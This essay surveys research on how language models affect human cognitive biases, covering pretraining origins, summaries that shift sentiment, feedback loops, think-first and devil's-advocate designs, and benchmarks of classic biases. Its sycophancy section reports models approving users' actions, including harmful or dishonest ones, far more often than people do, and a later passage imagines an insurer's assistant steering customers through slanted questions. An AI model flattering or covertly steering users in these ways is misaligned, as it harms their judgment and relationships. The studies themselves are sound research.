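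A second paper, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, suggests that the later stages of training mostly bring out or adjust existing patterns. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instruction data, three times per set with different random settings, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so much of the variation must have other causes.

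The original instruction tuning of OLMo also made some of its scores less like people's. Its score for belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32 and its certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13, but its belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. Later training can evidently move a bias in either direction.

It is plausible that models absorb these biases from human writing, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. The same grouping also appeared with Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in design.

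If models get their biases from human writing, that explains why they would share their users' biases but not why they would enlarge them. A model that learned the average person's bias would have an s of about 1 for the average user. The original experiments on people did not produce scores on this scale, so it is hard to tell whether the models were more or less biased than their users. The models are also all several generations old.

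### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or affirm its user regardless of the merits. It is the most worrying mechanism for anyone hoping to use models to reduce bias, because it makes the model's bias depend directly on the user's.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. It reports that the models approved 49% more often than people did. The figure is probably in percentage points, since the paper's chart for everyday advice labels each model with its distance from the human rate of 39%. The count included only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

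The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with 51% of them on average. A model that answered at random would side with half, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were sycophantic or had poor judgment. Poor judgment less easily explains the results of the third test, in which users mentioned harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on their own work, and the models endorsed 47% of these acts on average.

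Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first two, people imagined being the poster in a dispute where readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give in a preprint with the same title. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

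Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares the group that received approval with the group that received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
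| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which is what someone considering the opposite would look for.

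Users rated the approving model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. People may therefore give more weight to a model's advice as s rises, and developers who train models on users' ratings may unintentionally make them more sycophantic. People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it changed their judgments just as much.

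All these differences are between approval and disapproval, and no group went without advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral reply, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap of 1.04 points in the live chat could mean that the approving model made people surer of themselves, that the disapproving model made them less sure, or both. If disapproval caused most of the gap, the experiment supports the optimists, because a model that challenged people for eight turns made them more willing to apologise. The researchers also had no independent judgement of who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became surer may have been right.

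The experiment therefore cannot give a value for s. A model that only agrees returns the user's opinion at its original strength, but the user may become more confident in that opinion because the agreement seems to come from an independent source. People often described the approving model as objective or fair. In the second experiment, those who thought the adviser was more objective were also more affected by its approval.

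### Summaries that change the tone

A model can influence a decision without giving an opinion. Someone choosing headphones may read a model's summary of the reviews instead of the reviews themselves. If the summary is more favourable than the reviews, the reader is exposed to a framing effect and hasn't seen the original reviews to compare it with.

Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego had models summarise texts, and another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those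 who read the originals. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

For the test on people, the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the two results together don't show that a quarter of summaries have this effect. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 1.4% to 2.2% of product summaries across four models turned a negative review into a positive one. If 2% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be less than one point.

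When models summarized product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less likely to buy. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries from three of the models and 21% from the fourth, though a mistake by the model that labelled the texts could also count as a change. The overall average in the earlier version, 21.86%, covers news interviews as well as reviews. In the published version, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the average over all models is 26.42%, and about 10% of summaries overemphasized the beginning of the text. Of the 18 ways the researchers tried to reduce such problems, some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them.

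Summaries that companies already show to customers may lean the other way. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. Their main finding, according to Holtz in *Information Disclosure and AI*, was that the summaries were more positive than the reviews. Holtz asks whether this would hold with other measures of sentiment. The direction of the error seems to depend on the system and the material, so users cannot correct for it with a simple rule such as "the product is probably worse than it sounds".

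Models' summaries of history can also shift opinions when nobody has asked for a slant. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about two historical events, including a series of student protests in 1968, in either GPT-4o's default summaries or Wikipedia entries. Those who read the model's summaries expressed more liberal opinions afterwards. Daniel Karell, a Yale sociologist who worked on the study, said in PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the team wanted to know what happens when people routinely look things up with a chatbot.

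This experiment answers the objection that such effects appear only when researchers bias a model on purpose. It does not show that the summaries were less accurate than Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. It also does not show a model returning users' biases to them, because the default summaries push every reader in the same direction, whatever they believed beforehand. The effect therefore comes from the fixed lean c. Such a lean would increase the bias of some readers, reduce that of others and create a bias in readers who had none.

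Deliberately slanted models have the same kind of effect in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), participants' opinions moved towards the model's bias. The shift was slightly smaller among people who knew more about AI, though the relation was weak. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the researchers chose obscure topics, such as a US wildlife law of 1900, because few people would already have firm views on them. Firmly held opinions might have moved less.

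### Repeated use

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence that bias can grow as it passes between people and machines. Its main experiment had three steps.

First, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. This small bias mostly faded after the first quarter of the task.

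Next, the researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments. It classified 65% of new sets as sad. The bias grew from about 3 percentage points to 15, which corresponds to an s of about 5.

Finally, a new group of people judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer after each judgment and could then change their own. They switched 33% of the time when it disagreed with them. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's, also shifted toward "sad". They started with no overall bias, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials this had risen to 61.4%, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to the classifier's rate.

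The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human judgments were noisy. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and the pictures don't indicate which ones, the best way to match the labels is to answer "sad" every time. The researchers confirmed this by training the classifier on random labels with a 3-point bias, after which it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on correct labels with the same 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. The risk of exaggeration is therefore greatest where human judgments are inconsistent, which is also where people most want help.

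People did not enlarge the bias in the same way. When the researchers replaced the classifier with human participants who had studied the first group's answers, these participants chose "sad" 55% of the time, and the people who then saw their answers did not become measurably more biased. The classifier also had less effect on people who believed its answers came from a person. They ended up choosing "sad" 55% of the time, compared with 61% for those who knew the source.

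This result is striking, but the experiment differs from a person consulting a chatbot. The system was an image classifier that learned its task from a few thousand noisy labels, whereas a language model learns from an enormous range of text, some of it written to correct common errors. The experiment also did not complete a loop, because the people in the last step were not those in the first, and nobody trained a second classifier on their answers to see whether the bias would grow again. A bias might level off after one round, or disappear when people learn the right answers.

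Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a system in ordinary use that makes pictures from written descriptions. It showed white men in 85% of its images of financial managers, a bias the researchers had not introduced for the experiment. People who saw these images became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. Stable Diffusion is not a language model either.

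For chatbots, the equivalent loop could occur within a single long conversation. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, through "bidirectional belief amplification", until the user becomes isolated or, at the extreme, mentally ill. Each turn would be a round in the formula, with the user stating a belief more strongly and the model agreeing with the stronger version. The framework is meant to explain harm to vulnerable people and does not measure what happens to most users. Cheng and colleagues' live chat lasted eight turns, but they measured opinions only at the end, so it cannot show whether the effect grew from turn to turn.

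### Bias that remains after the aid is gone

If people learn a bias from a model, turning the model off will not remove it at once. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue and judged whether a patient had a fictitious disease by whether dark or light cells were more common. Some of them also saw a recommendation from an "AI" with each image. The recommendation was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on all ten with a particular 40/60 mix of colours.

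In the first experiment, with 169 students, those without help misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten images, compared with 2.21 for those with the AI. People could see the right answer and usually gave it, so the increase was almost entirely bias taken from the AI. The AI misclassified all ten images, and the aided group's average was only about 16% of the way from the unaided average to that total. But individual scores varied so widely that some people must have followed the AI much more than others. Those who made more of these errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful.

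In the second experiment, 100 people did the task with the AI and then judged 25 more images alone. They kept making the AI's characteristic errors. An organisation that compares staff with and without a tool could miss this harmful carryover if the unaided group had used the tool before. Professionals may also learn from a system in this way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. They seem to have worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

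Vicente and Matute's AI was a fixed set of deliberately wrong labels, so their experiments show how people respond to a biased adviser but not how often real advisers are biased in this way. The same process can also spread good judgment, as Glickman and Sharot found. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with several simple programs in turn, including one that was always correct and one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the program's.

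Participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. In follow-up studies where people worked with only one program for longer, the biased program produced a bias of 5.0 points and the accurate one cut the average error by 3.6 points. Both effects grew with practice. An accurate model could therefore train its users just as a biased one can, if it is accurate on the judgments they get wrong.

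People believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them equally. Users may therefore not notice that they are absorbing a model's bias, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired.

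## The case that the model's role decides the result

On the third view, a model's effect on people's bias depends on what the model does and whether the person has already made a judgment. Optimists tend to imagine a model that questions people, and pessimists one that gives them answers or agrees with them, so both could be right about the model they imagine. If the third view is correct, researchers should be able to change people's errors by changing only the model's role.

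### Four roles

A model can give an answer, ask questions, argue against the person's view, or check a judgment the person has already recorded.

When a model gives an answer, the user takes on part of the model's bias, as the formula for advice describes. If the user sees the answer before making their own estimate, it may also act as an anchor, and they have nothing of their own to compare it with.

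A model that only asks questions gives no estimate of its own, but its questions can still push a person's estimate in one direction. Suppose that asking why an estimate might be too high lowers it by 8 points. Someone who overestimated by 20 points now overestimates by 12, but someone with no bias now underestimates by 8, and someone who underestimated by 20 now underestimates by 28.

A model playing devil's advocate argues against whatever the user thinks, so it can be used without knowing the direction of the bias. But it also argues against correct judgments. Suppose people get 70 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. If the model's arguments change 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, people correct 6 wrong answers but abandon 7 right ones. To help these people, the arguments must change wrong answers at more than about 2.3 times the rate at which they change right ones.

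When a user writes down a judgment and then asks a model to check it, they have two opinions to compare. But the user's opinion already contains their bias, and writing it down may make them defend it. The model's opinion may also shift towards the user's when the prompt includes it.

### Giving the answer first

AI advice seems to make people less willing to say they don't know. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to judge 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people who received it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice only to 7%, though it also made them more likely to override the advice.

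A model that recommends answers should do more damage when its answers are worse. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommended a decision with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate, each at two levels of performance. It concluded that analysing the options may be better than recommending one when the AI performs poorly.

### Making people think first

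The best-known test of a different sequence predates language-model assistants. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

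Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. These three designs, meant to make people think first, worked about equally well. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| Help from the AI | All pictures | Pictures where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
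| Think-first designs | 57% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 points when they saw the suggestions immediately and by 22 points with the think-first designs, so the designs removed about half of the harm. The designs did not raise accuracy overall, which implies that people also relied less on the AI when it was right. From the table, their accuracy on the pictures the AI got right must have been about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

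*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar test with 240 trainee teachers in China. They read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that each participant who received advice saw six good ones and six with a plausible error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the student was quiet because of a lack of interest.

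| | Judged before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

After misleading advice, people who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while people who saw the AI first did worse. If the measured differences are accurate, judging first helps overall when more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the confidence interval for good advice includes a loss of about 12 points from judging first. With a loss that large, judging first would help overall only if more than 40% of recommendations were misleading. Half of the recommendations in the experiment were misleading, which is probably far more than a good model would produce.

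Thinking first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgments of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that when people had to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, think-first designs significantly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking.

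These experiments deliberately gave people wrong advice, so they show how well people resist a bias in the advice, not whether recording a judgment first reduces a bias they already have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a model's, but treats it as an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first estimate. Yan's results suggest that people who judge first can still change their minds. They went from a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the cases with good advice.

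### Checking a judgment

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4 system with 70 doctors. One version gave its opinion first, and the other responded to the doctor's own diagnosis. Both then set out where the two opinions agreed and differed. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the model they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the choice of next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better.

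The model alone scored about 87%, well above the unaided doctors, and people lose little by following an adviser that is usually right. That may explain why the trial seems to contradict the case for thinking first. The trial also measured accuracy rather than any particular bias, so the gain may have come mostly from the model's medical knowledge.

The trial also revealed a weakness of the checking role. When the doctor went first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases examined, even though the researchers had explicitly told the model to disregard the doctor's answer. When the model went first, its list included all three in one of the 29 cases examined.

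Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulated conversations based on 61 published medical cases. They tested 21 versions of eight models, some at several reasoning settings. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again when given a clinician's opinion. An expert's list of possible diagnoses that included the right one made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too, while a list that omitted it made them 5.4 points less likely to do so.

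Models vary widely around the second average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected. So s, the share of the user's bias that the model takes on in the earlier formula, is much larger for some models than for others. Researchers tried prompts that signalled the clinician's uncertainty on three models, and these recovered accuracy without losing the benefit of expert opinions. Software could also save the model's answer before giving it the doctor's, then show the two side by side. The model's first answer would then be independent of the doctor's bias, though later discussion could still change the model's opinion.

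### Asking questions

Questions can make people examine a model's work more carefully. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and they did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed to add nothing and may have been worse.

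These questions were about the AI's plan, so the experiment again concerns imported errors. Group decisions are a better test of whether a model can reduce people's own bias, because groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each group had ten facts about each candidate. All three members knew four of them, and each member alone knew two more. Each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so the group had to share them to find the best one.

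In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and suggested another candidate when people agreed too quickly. It did not have the candidates' details, so it could not supply the answer. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6%) chose the best candidate. Of the 46 groups in which the model messaged everyone, 26 (56.5%) did, and the result was the same in the 46 groups in which it messaged members privately.

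The model also made the discussions less one-sided. Groups that received public messages revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model. Groups that received private messages repeated shared facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed, but did not reveal significantly more privately held facts.

However, a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the model made unanimous votes much more common. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a dissenting member in a group whose majority was already right. The experiment also combined questions with summaries and counterarguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped. Even so, it is good evidence for the third view, because a model with no answer to give improved people's decisions.

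### Arguing the other side

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this role with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, saw one from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and then predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

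The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four ways. It argued against either RiskComp or the group's majority, and it either made three criticisms at the start or responded throughout the discussion.

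Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate than those with no devil's advocate. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four had any effect, the chance of at least one passing the usual significance test could be as high as about 19%. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants on whom RiskComp had been trained. For Black defendants with few earlier offences, the devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following wrong predictions. Its input included RiskComp's predictions but not the fact that the training data were skewed, so it had no particular basis for challenging the predictions in those cases.

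GPT-3.5's arguments against the majority had no significant effect, which is discouraging for efforts to correct a group's bias this way. But GPT-3.5 was much weaker than current models and sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it, so a stronger model might do better.

Two models can also argue with each other while a person judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims.

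A model with a political bias can play a similar role. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, a 2025 paper, reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from GPT-4o. People who used a partisan version performed better, were more engaged and showed less bias than those who used a neutral version. The benefits were larger when the model's politics opposed the person's own. However, people trusted the partisan versions less than was warranted by their performance and gave the neutral ones too much credit.

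One explanation, based on the formula for advice, is that an adviser with the opposite bias can cancel the user's. The paper's own concern is that neutral models may encourage automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) because they give people less reason to think. Its last experiment gave people two models, one on either side of their own view, and this closed the gap between how well they performed and how well they thought the models had helped. If the two models are equally far from the user's view, averaging them would leave that view unchanged, so any improvement in judgment would have to come from thinking about the disagreement.

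These trials seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people's opinions moved towards those of a slanted model. In that experiment, first reported in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans and Democrats talked to a model without being told it might be biased, then formed opinions on political topics and divided up a budget. These tasks were largely about preferences, so people had no correct answer to check the model against. Partisan models may therefore help people evaluate information better while still shifting what they want.

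### Effort, trust and benefit

The most practical objection to the more demanding roles is that people will stop using them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. In Chiang and colleagues' study, the groups with the highest accuracy rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise their work when a model asked questions as when it gave direct suggestions. A participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) saw no point in a devil's advocate if the outcome was the same, because "it's better to use less energy".

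Supporters of these roles can reply that a well-designed tool need not be unpleasant to use. The questions about assumptions did not make the writing tasks feel harder, and at least 95% of the doctors in both groups of Everett and colleagues' trial said they would use the system in their daily work. But the doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, and a single session cannot show whether people would still use a tool after a month. An easier tool could reduce bias more overall if more people kept using it. If a demanding tool reduces bias by 12 points but only 40% of people keep using it, the average reduction across everyone is 4.8 points. If an easier tool reduces bias by 6 points and 90% keep using it, the average is 5.4 points.

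Pessimists add that users can ask for the answer anyway. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first did not always follow the procedure, even with someone from the research team available to help. A designer can make the model refuse to give the answer. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant that questioned students about climate policy but would not make the decision for them. The students used it only in supervised sessions, whereas someone at home can open another chatbot. A hospital or an accounting firm has more control because its software can hide the model's opinion until employees record their own, though it cannot stop them from typing the first thing that comes to mind.

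The third objection is that a model can steer people through its choice of questions. An insurer's assistant could push a customer toward a policy without recommending one, by asking only what would happen to the customer's family after an accident. Users may find this harder to notice than a biased verdict, and it may not show up in their ratings. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better.

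Optimists can answer that a user who is asked a question can still reply that there is no good reason to change their mind, and that the questions can cover reasons on both sides. An organisation can also fix the questions in advance and check whether they move people's judgments in one direction. Checking is harder when the model generates new questions for each user, but generating them is also what lets it adapt a method to the user's problem.

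## Whether current models show the classic biases

To find out how biased a model's own verdicts are, researchers give it the classic tasks that psychologists gave people.

When Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on such tasks, it made several errors that people make, according to Kraishan's review of earlier work in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). One was the conjunction fallacy, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). In the best-known version, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

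In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. But Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found several biases in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, including the framing effect in the disease problem. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that seven models often made errors unlike human ones and gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

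### Belief tasks and preference tasks

Scoring belief tasks, which have correct answers, separately from preference tasks explains some of the disagreement. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put ten belief questions and six preference questions to 12 models, 100 times each. The models, dating from 2023 and 2024, were a large one, a smaller one and an older one from each of four developers.

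One preference question has two versions. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classified that pattern as human-like and taking the certain option both times as rational.

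The table shows how many questions each large model answered in the stated way more than half the time.

| Model | Human-like on preference questions (of 6) | Rational on belief questions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models' preferences were less human-like and their beliefs less rational. Claude 2 was human-like on only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was rational on only two belief questions. The same was true of smaller models compared with larger ones, although the difference in preferences was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more rational.

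In another belief task, models were shown a chart of a fluctuating series and asked to predict its next values. People tend to expect an unusually high or low value to persist longer than it does, and the smaller models made the same mistake. The larger models were nearly right about the next value but made this mistake when predicting five steps ahead. They also became more biased about the next value when they were told the rule that generated the series, although knowing the rule had not affected people in the original experiment.

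A large model from 2024 could therefore help with many probability errors, but it was likely to show the same framing effects as its user. However, the scoring of preferences is questionable. Someone who gambles in both versions of the $1,500 problem is as consistent as someone who never gambles, but Bini and colleagues put always gambling in a third category, "other". The models also saw both versions in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately. They may have noticed that the versions were equivalent, so the framing effect could be larger for a user who asks only one version.

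### How often models choose the biased answer

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.8 million responses. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, made 25 variants of each and presented every variant at five levels of detail. In one framing example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second surgeon sounds better but has a 17% mortality rate, so choosing that surgeon counts as biased.

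The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Larger models tended to be less biased. Availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More detailed prompts reduced it by up to 14.9%, but increased the tendency to blame a person's character instead of the situation by up to 8.8%.

These shares are hard to interpret because the scenarios have no control version. A model that picked at random between two answers would appear biased half the time. If a model chooses the wrong surgeon, the wording may have misled it, or it may have failed to subtract 83 from 100.

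Some of the "biased" answers may also be right. In another example from the paper, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other a dress shirt. The paper calls it biased to guess that the therapist is wearing the shirt, arguing that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. If 30% of electricians and 5% of therapists wear overalls when they meet people, the odds are about 8 to 1 that the therapist is the one in the shirt. The example is meant to illustrate representativeness, or judging probability by resemblance to a type. This was one of the biases on which the models did worst. If many of the test scenarios resemble this one, the models' poor results on it partly reflect good judgment.

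### Moral dilemmas

People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models have this bias more strongly than people do. In the first of its four studies, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

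The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not do. If one person asks whether to report a colleague's fraud and another asks whether to keep quiet about it, a model that says "no" to both gives them opposite advice about the same situation. GPT-4o was an exception, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

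Both biases appeared again when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and when they used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In the last study, a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training had neither.

Omission bias can be defended in an adviser that knows little about a case, because advising someone to act on a misunderstanding may do more harm than advising them to wait. The bias towards "no" can't be defended this way, because whether it favours acting or not acting depends on how the question is worded. It is an example of the fixed lean c in the earlier formula, because it does not depend on what the user believes. Its effect on users is unknown. Maier told Dolan that the research examined only the models' advice, not people's reactions to it.

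Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views could not be upheld. A study that presents each dilemma in only one format may therefore be measuring the effect of that format rather than the models' moral views.

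### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Psychologists attribute many human biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. If a reasoning model's written steps work like slow thinking, its bias should shrink as it writes more of them. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026.

The test used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, from a collection of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had built. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, which adds the feature that is supposed to cause the bias. The model answers both by choosing from a numbered scale. Its bias score is:

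s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the model's average answers in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of answer options. The constant k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. If a high anchor raises a model's average answer from 4.0 to 5.5 on an 11-point scale, its score is 1.5 / 10, or 0.15. A score of 0 means the added feature did not change the average answer.

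Kraishan ran seven models from four families, pairing each reasoning model with a counterpart that does not reason at length. The reasoning models had limits of up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) for their reasoning. Each model answered every version ten times under each setting, for 12,350 calls.

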